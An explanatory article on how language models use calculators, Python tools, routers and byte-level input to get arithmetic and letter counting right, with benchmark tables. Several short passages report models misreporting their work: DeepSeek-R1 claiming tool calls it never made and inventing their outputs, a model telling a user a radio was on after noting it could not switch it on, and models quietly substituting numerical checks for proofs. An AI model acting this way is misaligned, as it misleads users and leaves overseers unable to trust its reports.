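To multiply 48,271,639 by 73,905,284, the model can write `print(48271639 * 73905284)`. A tokeniser that groups digits in threes from the left splits the numbers into 482·716·39 and 739·052·84. The model has to copy these six tokens in the right order, but it doesn't have to work out what each digit is worth or carry anything. Python reads the digits as characters, turns them into two whole numbers and multiplies them to get 3,567,529,189,440,476.

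Python's whole numbers can be as long as the computer's memory allows, so this result is exact.

Tokenisation matters again when the model copies the result into its answer. Python prints 3567529189440476, which the same tokeniser splits into 356·752·918·944·047·6. To write the number with commas, the model has to regroup the digits into 3, 567, 529, 189, 440 and 476, none of which matches a token in the result. It can avoid this by having Python print the commas, with `print(f"{48271639 * 73905284:,}")`.

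### How models learned to call tools

In 2021, OpenAI published GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school word problems with written solutions. The solutions contain marks around each calculation, as in "48/2 = <<48/2=24>>24". A model trained on them learned to write the marks through ordinary next-token prediction. When it wrote the equals sign inside a mark, software calculated the result and inserted it in place of the model's own prediction.

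Gao, Madaan and colleagues went further in late 2022 with PAL, short for program-aided language models. Their prompt contained a few word problems with solutions written as Python programs. The model then wrote a program for a new problem, and Python ran it. This needed no extra training, since the model had already learned to program from its training text. They also built GSM-Hard, which replaces the small numbers in GSM8K-style problems with large ones. The model solved around 60 per cent of these problems when it wrote programs, but less than a quarter when it reasoned in words.

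Both methods relied on people to show the model where a calculation belonged. Toolformer, published by Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues in 2023, had the model find such places itself. The model, which had about 6 billion parameters, inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text, and software ran them. The researchers kept a call only if its result made the text after it easier to predict. For example, if a sentence reports that 400 of 1,400 people passed a test, the call Calculator(400 / 1400) returns 0.29, which helps the model predict "29%". They trained the model on the text with the useful calls included. Toolformer could not use the result of one call as the input to another.

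Current models learn longer sequences of calls through reinforcement learning. The model works on many problems with real tools, and a program or another model scores each attempt. Training makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. Nobody has to mark where a call should go, because attempts with a useful call succeed more often. The tool's output appears in the text, but the model didn't write it, so developers commonly leave it out of the training signal, as *The Bicameral Model* does.

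AI companies publish few details about how they train models to use tools. The *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* reports that OpenAI's 2025 models learned to use tools inside their written reasoning, so they can calculate something, read the result and continue thinking. Anthropic trained Claude on thousands of successful examples that use its standard tools, such as a command line and a text editor. It advises developers to use these tools in their exact formats, because Claude calls them more reliably than custom tools that do the same job.

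### Code tools in current products

Anthropic runs some tools on its own servers, including web search and code execution. Once a developer switches these on, Claude may run several programs before replying. The developer's own software runs most other tools, including the command line.

OpenAI recommends offering a model fewer than about 20 functions at the start, as a soft limit, because models are more accurate with fewer. Its models from GPT-5.4 onwards can search a larger collection of tools and load one when needed.

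Running code that a model has just written is risky, so the surrounding software usually restricts what the code can do. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) tested language models as auditors of medical prediction networks, using a Python tool with such limits. The tool started a new process in an empty folder for every call and stopped it after 60 seconds. It also blocked imports of other software and the file functions of the NumPy library.

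Companies can also give users a program directly instead of using the model. In September 2026, *Google AI Overviews Character Counter Tool* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Google's AI Overviews now show an interactive character counter for searches such as "character counter". The counter is reliable because it is ordinary software. But it measures the length of a text, which does not by itself show how many p's are in "Google".

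### Scores with and without tools

A comparison from 2025 that still circulates has GPT-5 scoring 26.3 per cent on FrontierMath with Python and 13.5 per cent without. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) confirms the score with Python, but its table has no score without tools. Both numbers are also out of date, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6 per cent for that model on the benchmark's hardest tier.

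Tests can also combine tools, which makes it hard to tell how much each one helped. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page about Anthropic's results on the benchmark of that name, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8 per cent without tools and 64.7 per cent with them. The tools included web search as well as code, and the benchmark's 2,500 questions cover many fields, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from calculation.

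Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, isolated the effect of a calculator by giving seven models the same problems with no calculator, with a compulsory calculator call, and with the choice of whether to call it. The tasks included squaring 1,000 numbers of 4 to 40 digits and solving the 1,319 word problems of GSM-Hard.

| Model | Squares, no calculator | Squares, compulsory call | Word problems, no calculator | Word problems, compulsory call |
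|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 100% | 72% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 11% | 100% | 66% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1% | 100% | 59% | 55% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 1% | 100% | 62% | 57% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0% | 66% | 52% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 18% | 2% |

Wu and colleagues capped each answer at 512 tokens, which leaves little room to write out a long multiplication. The average number had 22 digits, and squaring a number of that length by the school method takes 484 single-digit products. The scores without a calculator would probably be higher with a larger token limit, and GPT-5.5's 81 per cent is remarkable under this one.

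On word problems, requiring models to use a calculator helped only GPT-5.5. It corrected about 4 per cent of that model's answers and made about 1 per cent wrong that had been right. For Gemma, it corrected about 8 per cent and made about 12 per cent wrong. The calculator makes no mistakes, so the new errors must come from how the models used it. One likely reason is that the models had to call the calculator before answering, so they had to turn the whole problem into an expression when they would otherwise have reasoned in steps.

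### When the model does not call

A tool helps only if the model uses it. When Wu and colleagues let the models choose whether to use a calculator, the models differed widely in how often they called it. The middle column below covers a third task, multiplying two to seven shorter numbers together.

| Model | Squares | Products of 2–7 numbers | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 66% | 29% |
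| GPT-OSS 120B | 97% | 61% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 100% | 97% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 56% | 11% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Mistral lost the most by not calling the calculator, which would have corrected 656 of its squares. Mistral made no call for 305 of them. GPT-5.5's choices look sensible on average, because it called most often where its unaided arithmetic was weakest. It still skipped many calls that would have helped on the word problems, but this lowered its score only slightly. It scored 73 per cent when it could choose whether to call and 75 per cent when it had to call, and it would have scored 76 per cent by always choosing the better option.

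A model's answer about whether it needs help is a poor predictor of whether it will call a tool. Wu and colleagues asked models whether they needed help, without mentioning a tool. GPT-5.5 rarely answered that it did, yet it sometimes used the calculator on the same problems.

The hidden states were more informative for most of the open models. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier on them to predict whether a model would fail a problem unaided, and let the classifier decide when to call the calculator. On word problems, this reduced Qwen3's calculator use from 63 to 34 per cent of problems, while its score stayed about the same, going from 61 to 62 per cent. On the products, however, GPT-OSS fell from 100 to 91 per cent because the classifier allowed too few calls. Calculator calls carried no penalty in their tests, so making fewer of them had no benefit on pure arithmetic.

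Small changes to the instructions can affect whether a model uses a calculator more than the model's ability does. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) trained small models to either solve a sum directly or use a calculator. The instructions for the Qwen3 models said that solving directly was preferred. Under the same instructions, the Gemma 3 model never called the calculator, so the researchers had to write different ones for it.

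Models run code much more often on problems that suit programming. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that, on a set of mathematics problems chosen to encourage code, Claude Opus 4 ran code for 99.8 per cent and GPT-5 for 73.7 per cent. Models that reason before answering used code considerably more often than models that don't.

These rates are for mathematics. A model may be less likely to use a tool for a question about the letters in a word, because the question looks trivial. Anthropic advises developers against tools when the extra round trip takes longer than the task. This advice is sensible for most short questions, but the voice assistant that miscounted the e's in "seventeen" also failed to pass an easy-looking question to something more reliable.

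### Copying the input

When a model calls a tool, it has to write the input correctly. If it writes 48217639 instead of 48271639, Python multiplies the wrong number and returns no error.

The squaring test suggests that good models rarely make copying errors with ordinary numbers. To get a square right, a model had to copy a number averaging 22 digits into the call and then copy a result of about 44 digits into the answer. Four of the six models in the table did so for nearly all of the 1,000 problems. Mistral's 66 per cent probably reflects some copying errors as well as badly formed expressions, which Wu and colleagues didn't separate.

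Numbers with varied digits are easier to copy into a tool call than long, repetitive strings. In the copying tests with strings of 0s and 1s, leading models often lost their place. If a model had to count the b's in a string of 300 b's but wrote 310 of them into the code, the code would return the wrong answer.

The format of the call can also cause errors. In JSON, every quotation mark, backslash and line break inside text must be escaped, which means replacing it with a code that starts with a backslash. OpenAI found that mistakes are more likely when the input is long, such as hundreds of lines of code, and introduced a type of tool with GPT-5 that accepts plain text. GPT-5 scored about the same with both formats on a standard test of software repairs, so escaping errors were probably not a large problem on that test.

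The safest approach is for the model to copy nothing. OpenAI advises developers to have their software fill in any input it already has. In *Computation, not weight access*, the software loaded the prediction network's numbers into Python in advance, so the model could refer to them by name. A program that opens a document can count its letters or return the text between two positions without the model reproducing the document. This would avoid the thousands of written steps that the hardest task in *SyntaxBench* requires.

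### Choosing the wrong formula

A calculator can correctly evaluate an expression that doesn't answer the question. One GSM-Hard problem says that a robe takes 2,287,720 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and asks for the total. The right expression is 2287720 + 2287720 / 2, which gives 3,431,580. If the model writes only 2287720 / 2, the calculator returns 1,143,860, which is only the amount of white fibre.

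This limits how much a calculator helps with word problems. GPT-5.5 got about 24 per cent of the problems wrong both with and without the calculator, although it could square 40-digit numbers without error when it had one. Some of these failures may not be the model's fault, because swapping large random numbers into a school problem can produce nonsense, such as someone giving away more eggs than they have. But mistakes in setting up a problem must account for much of the gap in accuracy between word problems and plain multiplication.

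Letter counting can go wrong in a similar way. Python treats capital and small letters as different characters, so `"Raspberry".count("r")` returns 2, although a person would count three. The model has to convert the word to lower case first. Tokenisation doesn't cause this error, because Python receives every letter.

If a problem in higher mathematics asks for a proof that something holds for all whole numbers, a program that checks the first million has not proved it. *From Proof to Program* found that models with a code tool often used such results in place of an argument, and that the problem got worse with more calls to the tool. It appeared in 54.3 per cent of the solutions that the paper classed as high-risk. Weaker models' solutions tended to include phrases such as "one numerically finds" that revealed the substitution, while stronger models such as GPT-5 used the program's output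 without saying so.

### Reporting the result

A model can still give the wrong answer after Python returns the right number. The result is added to the model's input as tokens, which influence the next prediction but don't determine it. If the model has already written a different answer in its reasoning, that answer is also in the input and can influence the prediction.

*When to Trust Tools?* (2026) calls one form of this failure "Tool Ignored". The researchers detected it by having a language model judge, for each solution, whether the code had returned a correct result. Llama 3.2 3B may have failed in a similar way in the squaring test, where it called the calculator for all 1,000 problems and got none right. On the word problems, requiring it to call the tool turned 219 of its correct answers into wrong ones and corrected only 10. Wu and colleagues conclude that the problem is how the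 model uses the tool or its output, since the same calculator worked for other models.

A model can also report a result that no tool produced. *Large Language Model enabled Mathematical Modeling* (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 a tool for looking up the functions of an optimisation library. The model occasionally claimed to have used a tool that it had never called, and made up the output. Instructing it to use the tool more often did not improve its results much.

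Reinforcement learning may encourage this. In *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), OpenAI explains that a reasoning model can learn to lie about completing a task because it is rewarded for appearing to succeed. In its example, a user asked a model to switch on a Wi-Fi radio. The model noted in its reasoning that it could not, then told the user that the radio was on. In a large set of conversations meant to represent normal ChatGPT use, OpenAI found deception in 4.8 per cent of o3's replies and 2.1 per cent of GPT-5's when it reasoned first. These figures cover all kinds of deception, not just invented tool results. In OpenAI's own test, the newer GPT-6 Astra was about a third as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to make false statements about what it could do.

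The surrounding software can catch an invented result more easily than a wrong formula. A real call leaves a record of the code and its output, so a program can check whether the call took place and whether the number in the answer matches the output. That check would miss the wrong formula behind the robe answer of 1,143,860.

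## What are expert modules, and what decides when one is used?

An expert module is a component, such as a calculator or a small language model for one kind of task, that receives only certain inputs. A component called a router picks a module for each input. A model that writes a tool call chooses both whether the question needs a calculator and what to enter. Other designs leave the first choice to a separate program, or build the calculator into the network so that the model never has to write a call.

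### The MRKL design

In 2022, the company AI21 Labs introduced a well-known design of this kind called MRKL (pronounced "miracle"), short for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) describes a router that sends each input to the module that suits it best. Some modules are neural, such as a large general language model or smaller specialised ones. Others are symbolic, meaning ordinary software that follows exact rules, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database query. The module's output can be the final answer, or the router can pass it to another module. If no module fits, the input goes to the general language model, so the system can still answer unexpected questions.

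Karpas and colleagues argue that a language model has gaps that more training won't close. Its parameters can't contain today's exchange rate or a company's client list. It is also poorly suited to some calculations. GPT-3 and AI21's own Jurassic-1 added two-digit numbers well but gave nonsensical answers to four-digit sums. Karpas and colleagues expect larger models and better data to help, but not to match the robustness of "an HP calculator from the 1970s". They argue that some tasks should be handed to exact software, but take no firm position on which ones.

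They also had a practical reason. Training a large model on a new task can make it worse at old ones, whereas adding a module leaves the existing modules unchanged and requires retraining only the router.

### Getting the sum out of the sentence

A neural module accepts a question as written, but a calculator needs exact numbers and an operation. The router therefore has to convert "I lost one ball" into "subtract 1". Karpas and colleagues tested how reliably Jurassic-X, AI21's MRKL system, could do this for simple sums. They used a 7-billion-parameter Jurassic model and trained only ten extra vectors added to the start of its input.

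In the main experiment, the system was trained on 40 sums of one-digit numbers and tested on numbers of up to nine digits. The GPT-3 scores came from an earlier paper, which reported none for six digits or more.

| Digits in each number | Jurassic-X, addition | Jurassic-X, multiplication | GPT-3, addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 80.4% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 25.5% |
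| 5 | 100% | 100% | 9.3% |
| 6 | 100% | 98% | – |
| 7 to 9 | 100% | 100% | – |

These scores measure different skills. GPT-3 had to work out the sum, so its errors are mostly wrong sums. Jurassic-X only had to pass two numbers and an operation to the calculator, so all its errors come from passing the wrong inputs. The experiment shows that a model trained on one-digit examples can learn to copy nine-digit numbers, but it doesn't show that the model learned to add them.

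After training on numbers written as digits, the system got only 15.6 per cent right on questions with numbers written as words, such as "How much is twenty seven plus thirteen". The calculator was still exact, so the failures came from the numbers it received. When the system was trained on words and tested on digits, it got 98.7 per cent right. Karpas and colleagues point out that the tokeniser splits the two forms differently. A system trained on digits may also have learned only to copy them, while one trained on words had to learn to convert "twenty seven" into 27.

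Accuracy could also fall when questions used operations or combinations missing from the training examples. A system trained on addition alone got 97 per cent on multiplication but 47.7 per cent on division. One trained only on single operations correctly answered 1 per cent of questions like "what is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8". Broader training helped. When the training examples covered about half of the 29 possible two-step formulas, accuracy on the others exceeded 90 per cent for 22 of the 29. So a MRKL router can be reliable, but its builders have to anticipate how people will phrase their questions.

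### Three places for the decision

Researchers have since tried several ways to decide when a calculator should run:

| What decides | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate router | Classifies the question before the model runs | Can skip the model completely | Covers only the kinds of question it was built for |
| The model | Writes a tool call in its output | Can call at any point in its reasoning | May skip a useful call or write a faulty one |
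| The network's layers | A built-in module takes numbers from the hidden states | Needs no extra tokens | Limited to the built-in operations |

The table leaves out mixed designs, in which software uses the model's hidden states to decide whether it should call a tool.

### A router on a Raspberry Pi

*Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen, 2026) compared a separate router with a model that chooses its own tools. Both ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and used Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. The test had 25 questions each on arithmetic, algebra, logic and school word problems. Exact programs can solve the first three kinds, so the router sends only word problems to the model.

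The router replaces each part of a question with one of 12 types, so "Calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. It then checks this sequence with a finite automaton, which moves between a small number of states as it reads each item and ends in either "accept" or "reject". Each kind of question has its own automaton. A learning algorithm called L* builds each one by using Phi-4-mini, or a simple set of rules, to check whether sample sequences belong to that kind, and then tests the result on 40 labelled questions. Classifying a question takes under 0.05 milliseconds and doesn't involve the language model.

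The tool-calling agent used the same model, with the solvers available as tools, and wrote one call per question. Sadhu and colleagues also tested having the model write a Python program.

| System | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic | Word problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router, up to 512 tokens of reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 98.3% |
| Router, up to 30 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 78.0% |
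| Model writes Python | 96% | 88% | 16% | 88% | 72.0% |
| Tool-calling agent | 95% | 76% | 59% | 5% | 58.7% |

The difference of almost 40 points between the best router and the agent overstates the benefit of routing. About 22 of those points come from word problems, which the router sends to the same language model the agent uses. The router lets the model write out its reasoning, while the agent had to produce a call or a number straight away. On the other three kinds of question, the router scored 100 per cent and the agent averaged 77. The agent often failed to call the logic solver and wrote malformed calls for algebra. The logic comparison may also be unequal, because the paper lists the agent's logic tool as taking an answer as its input, rather than the facts and rules.

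Small models are often poor at using tools, as Llama 3.2 3B was in the squaring test by Wu and colleagues, and a router helps them by removing that step. We can conclude little from this about models that call tools well.

The questions were also easy to sort. A router with hand-written rules classified every one correctly and reached 99.0 per cent overall accuracy. People's questions often combine types, and this router had no way to send the sums inside a word problem to the calculator. The model did the sums itself, taking over two minutes per problem on the Raspberry Pi, while questions sent to exact solvers took 1 to 11 milliseconds.

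### How well models judge their own needs

If the model makes the decision, it has to call a tool when it would otherwise fail. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters did this on 4,000 arithmetic problems. They counted a model as needing the calculator for a problem if it gave a wrong answer at least once in ten attempts without it. They then offered the calculator and recorded whether the model used it.

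| Model | Needed it but didn't call | Called without needing it | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% |

The total mismatch is a poor measure of harm, because an unnecessary calculator call wastes a little time while a missed one often leads to a wrong answer. Judged by harm, Qwen3 8B made the best choices of the four models, although its total mismatch was the second highest.

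The hidden states often contained the information that a call was needed. Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed the calculator and another to predict whether the model would call it. In the late layers, at the end of the question, the two probes relied on nearly perpendicular directions. In most cases where the model's action didn't match its need, the first probe had predicted the need correctly.

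*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar information in six models with up to 70 billion parameters. By default, these models called tools too often. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Instructions to use tools sparingly reduced necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones. When asked to reason first about whether they needed a tool, the Llama models wrote that they would call one and then produced no valid call.

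Sun and colleagues therefore let a probe decide whether to call a tool. The probe uses the model's hidden states just before the reply starts. The software then writes the opening words of the reply, such as a sentence saying that the model needs a tool. This cut tool calls by 38 per cent and lowered accuracy by 1.7 per cent. The method is a kind of router that uses the model's hidden states instead of the text of the question.

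### A calculator inside the network

Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, gave a language model direct access to the exact arithmetic of the chip it runs on. Their Integrated Gated Calculator is a module of 17 million parameters that they inserted after layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B. If a user asks "What is 17 times 24?", it works as follows:

1. The module waits until the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, so that the whole question is available.
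2. An attention step collects information from the question's hidden states and produces probabilities for each digit of the two numbers and for the operation.
3. The module takes the most probable options, in this case 17, 24 and multiplication. It converts the digits into real numbers, and the chip calculates 408.
4. A second trained part turns the digits of the result into vectors and adds them to the hidden states of the reply. Learned weights, called gates, control how much it adds. They should be close to zero when a question needs no calculation.

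The remaining layers then write out the answer. The model needs no written steps, and no other software has to run.

Training normally works backwards from an error in the output to find out how each parameter should change. The calculator in step 3 prevents this because it needs definite digits, and choosing them is an all-or-nothing step. Dietz and Klakow got around this by training step 2 separately to produce the right digits and operation, leaving Llama's own parameters unchanged.

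The module was tested on a standard set of arithmetic questions with numbers of up to five digits, and compared with an ordinary add-on module of the same size trained on the same data.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with the calculator | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the ordinary module | 95% | 88% | 22% | 75% |
| PaLM 535B, examples in the prompt only | 94% | 96% | 91% | 97% |

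The comparison with the ordinary module shows that most of the improvement comes from the calculator rather than the additional training. It is fairer than the comparison with PaLM, a much larger Google model that had no special training for these questions. Since the calculation is exact, the remaining errors must come from collecting the numbers or writing out the result.

Tokenisation affected the design of Dietz and Klakow's module. Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so the fourth digit from the left always starts the second token, while the fourth digit from the right can be anywhere in a token, depending on the length of the number. The module often failed to learn when they lined numbers up on the right, as people do on paper, but it worked once they lined them up on the left.

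The module is much less flexible than a tool call. It handles numbers only up to a length fixed in advance, ten digits in this version, and does one calculation per question. Dietz and Klakow tested it on simply worded questions, not on word problems. Each new kind of operation would need its own module and training, while a model with a Python tool can run almost any program.

### Routers that choose between models

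A router can also choose between language models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to pick either a fast model or one that reasons before answering. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the choice depended on the type and complexity of the request, whether it needed tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard". The router also learned from users' behaviour.

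The router worked badly at first, and OpenAI soon announced a fix (Fortune, 2025). Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who has studied such routers, told Fortune that they give inconsistent results. In December, OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on the $5 subscription, and made GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model of its series, their default (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*).

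Businesses also use routers to protect private data and save money. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that checks up to thirteen properties of a request, such as its language, length, subject and whether it contains personal data. The operator writes rules that combine these checks to decide where each request goes. A hospital can require that sensitive questions go only to models on its own computers, while a software company can send each request to the cheapest suitable model. Simple checks take less than a millisecond, and those that need a neural network take 10 to 120 milliseconds.

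In ChatGPT's voice mode, the voice model decides when to use a stronger model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* explains that it delegates questions that need web search or deeper reasoning, and can keep talking in the meantime. At launch, the stronger model was GPT-5.5 (Willison, 2026). Delegation is much like a tool call in which the tool is another language model. Its weakness is that the less capable model has to recognise when a question is too hard for it, which the voice model failed to do in the "seventeen" video that Landymore describes.

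### The experts in a mixture of experts

Many large models use a design called a mixture of experts, whose experts have little to do with expert modules. They are feed-forward blocks inside the network. An ordinary layer has one such block, which processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer has many and uses only a few for each token. For a toy layer with four experts, two of them active at a time, the steps are:

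1. After the attention step, the layer multiplies the token's hidden state by a small matrix, the router. This gives one score per expert, for example 2, 1, 0 and −1.
2. Softmax turns the scores into weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.
3. The layer selects the two experts with the highest weights and skips the others.
4. Each selected expert transforms the hidden state with its own matrices. Suppose the outputs are [1, 0] and [0, 2].
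5. The layer multiplies each output by its weight and adds them up: 0.64 × [1, 0] + 0.24 × [0, 2] = [0.64, 0.48]. It adds this to the token's hidden state.

The next token goes through the same steps and may get different experts, and the next layer has its own router and experts. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, each token uses 4 of the 32 experts in a layer. This saves computation because a model can have a very large number of parameters but use only a small part of them for each token. The router and the experts learn together while the model trains to predict text, without anyone assigning subjects to the experts. An additional training goal usually spreads the tokens evenly among them.

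Each expert tends to handle a mix of subjects, although researchers long expected each to take on just one, such as medicine or mathematics. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested this in *RouterInterp* on gpt-oss-20b and a smaller open model, OLMoE. For each expert, they identified the 20 features of the text that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert covered one subject, its 20 features would all fall into one group. In gpt-oss-20b they fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with about 16.6 for features picked at random, so the experts were only somewhat more coherent than chance. One expert was active for both programming directives and "spices and herbs".

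Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why experts might not specialise by subject. Unrelated topics rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without interfering. Tokens are also meant to be spread evenly across experts, and a long medical text would overload a medical expert.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, conclude instead that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. One early expert in OLMoE is active on "amine" in "glutamine" and promotes word pieces that continue chemical names, which looks like part of assembling words from tokens. Given such a description, a language model could usually predict whether an expert was active, scoring above 0.8 out of 1 for most experts.

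Herbst and colleagues tested their descriptions on the texts where an expert had the strongest effect. Half of their examples were positive, so always answering "active" would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues sampled more widely and made only 15 per cent of their examples positive, which lowers that baseline to 0.26. On Lasy and colleagues' test, Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b, and Lasy and colleagues' own method scored 0.49. An expert may well do one narrow task where its effect is strongest and many others elsewhere. Neither study supports the idea that experts in general correspond to broad subjects.

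The experts in a mixture of experts process one token at a time and produce vectors, which the layer adds together. They don't each answer the question, as a panel of specialists would. None of them is a calculator, because each is made of the same kind of learned matrices as any other feed-forward block. Qwen3 30B-A3B has such experts in its layers, yet it got hardly any squares right in Wu and colleagues' test without a calculator.

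### Have language models caught up with a 1970s calculator?

Part of Karpas and colleagues' forecast about language models without tools now looks too pessimistic. GPT-3 got 9.3 per cent of five-digit sums right, but by June 2026 three leading models could multiply two nine-digit numbers without an error in the *LLM Mental Math* test.

But the forecast was about robustness, and a calculator is right practically every time. The three models' 105 correct answers in that test are still compatible with an error rate of almost 3 per cent. GPT-5.5 made far more errors in Wu and colleagues' squaring test, where it had no calculator and less room for written steps.

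Models are further behind when they answer without written steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve over 90 per cent of three-digit multiplications this way, but that five-digit ones are too hard even for leading models. Its tests included Claude Opus 4.5, and newer models may do better. So far the forecast has held for answers without written steps, but nobody has published a test large enough to settle it for answers with long written reasoning.

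The question matters less than it did in 2022, because leading models now have calculators and code tools. MRKL's main idea has become normal practice, but most products leave out its separate router and let the model choose the tool and write the input.

One reason is that the need for a calculation often becomes clear only partway through a problem. A router that classifies the question at the start runs before those calculations are known, while a model can call a calculator as it reasons, use the result and call it again. Adding a tool is also easier, because a model that has learned to call tools usually needs only a description of the new one in its input, whereas a MRKL router needs retraining for each new module. Strong models can also extract the numbers from many kinds of wording without the separate training that Jurassic-X required.

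A model that decides for itself when to make a call sometimes skips one it needs. Developers can limit this by making a call compulsory for certain tasks, which amounts to a simple router. Separate routers remain useful where the model is small, where every request to a large model costs money, or where some data must not leave a company's own computers.

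## Would models do better if they read letters or bytes directly?

Written steps, code tools and routers all work around tokens, whereas a byte-level model doesn't use them. It reads "strawberry" as ten numbers, one per letter, and the number for r, 114, occurs three times. Byte-level models have an advantage in spelling and editing text because they don't have to recover the letters from their parameters, as a model that reads st·raw·berry does. The advantage is smaller than one might expect, and the input is much longer.

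### What tokens make harder

Xue, Barua and colleagues (2022) write in *ByT5* that a byte-level model can process any language straight away, copes better with noisy text, and needs no separate program to split its input. For example, a typo that drops the first t from "dictionary" changes most of its tokens, as in the splits listed earlier, but the other nine letters keep the same byte values.

One bracket or space can determine whether a program runs. Changing one letter in a DNA sequence can alter how a tokeniser splits the letters around it. Valentin Hofmann, one of the developers of the byte-level model Bolmo, told LMU Munich that many areas of science depend on this low-level structure.

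A fixed vocabulary also encodes some languages less efficiently than others. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, measured the tokeniser of Qwen3.8, an open Chinese model. Its tokens cover 4.35 bytes of English on average and 3.84 bytes of Chinese. Because an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character takes three, 1,000 characters come to about 230 tokens in English and 780 in Chinese. The gap is smaller for texts with the same content, since Chinese needs fewer characters. Still, 64 per cent of the Chinese tokens were single characters, and the tokeniser often splits a word into several tokens.

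Text in scripts that are rare in a tokeniser's training data takes many more tokens. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) reports that models typically have no merges for the Amharic script, so its characters reach the model as separate bytes. The Amharic greeting "selam" has three characters of three bytes each and takes nine tokens, while "hello" usually takes one. Companies charge by the token, so Amharic speakers pay more for the same conversation.

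Reading bytes would narrow this gap, but only by making English longer. A text of 1,000 Amharic characters would still take about 3,000 units, while the same length of English would go from 230 to 1,000. UTF-8 itself favours the Latin alphabet. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) cites MYTE, an encoding that tries to treat languages more fairly by building its codes from meaningful parts of words.

### The price of a longer input

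Reading bytes takes more computation because the same text becomes a longer sequence. *Kronecker Embeddings* gives the example of an English sentence of 200 tokens that becomes about 1,000 bytes. Attention then has to process 500,500 pairs of positions instead of 20,100, about 25 times as many, while the feed-forward blocks do five times as much work. A model that writes one byte at a time also needs five times as many forward passes to produce the same sentence.

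ByT5, Google's early byte-level model, has this drawback because it uses the design of an earlier Google model, T5, and takes in the bytes without first shortening the sequence.

Most later designs shorten the byte sequence inside the network. A few small layers read the bytes and combine neighbouring ones into groups, often called patches, with one vector for each. A large main network processes these vectors, and a few more small layers turn the results back into bytes. If a patch averages four or five bytes, the main network handles about as many positions as it would in a token-based model. The designs differ mainly in how they decide where a patch ends.

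The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, uses a small separate model to estimate how hard the next byte is to predict, and starts a new patch where prediction is hard. After "strawb", the letters "erry" are almost certain, so they can share a patch. The next word is much harder to predict, so a new patch starts there. The main network therefore does more work on the difficult parts of a text. Inflection AI's *One Brain, Many Tongues* describes a multilingual version of BLT that adds only 4 per cent new parameters.

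H-Net, short for hierarchical network, learns where to divide text while it learns to predict it. Cartesia, a company that sells speech software, explains that a routing module compares neighbouring positions and uses their similarity to form groups, which the network can group again. Cartesia's *From Tokens to Bytes I* shows "The end of tokens" split first into its four words and then into "The end of" and "tokens". In the company's tests from October 2026, H-Nets with one level of grouping needed as little as a fifth of the computation of comparable token-based models. A version with two levels matched an open model of 3 billion parameters while using a tenth of the computation and data. The first H-Nets had their largest advantage on Chinese, code and DNA, which ordinary tokenisers fit worst.

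*From Bytes to Ideas* uses fixed levels instead. Its autoregressive U-Net, a network that shortens the sequence and then expands it again, combines bytes into words, words into pairs, and pairs into groups of up to four words. "The cat sat on" would become four vectors, then two, then one. The deeper levels predict the next few words instead of the next byte, so they mostly capture meaning, while the outer levels handle spelling.

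### Converting a token-based model: Bolmo

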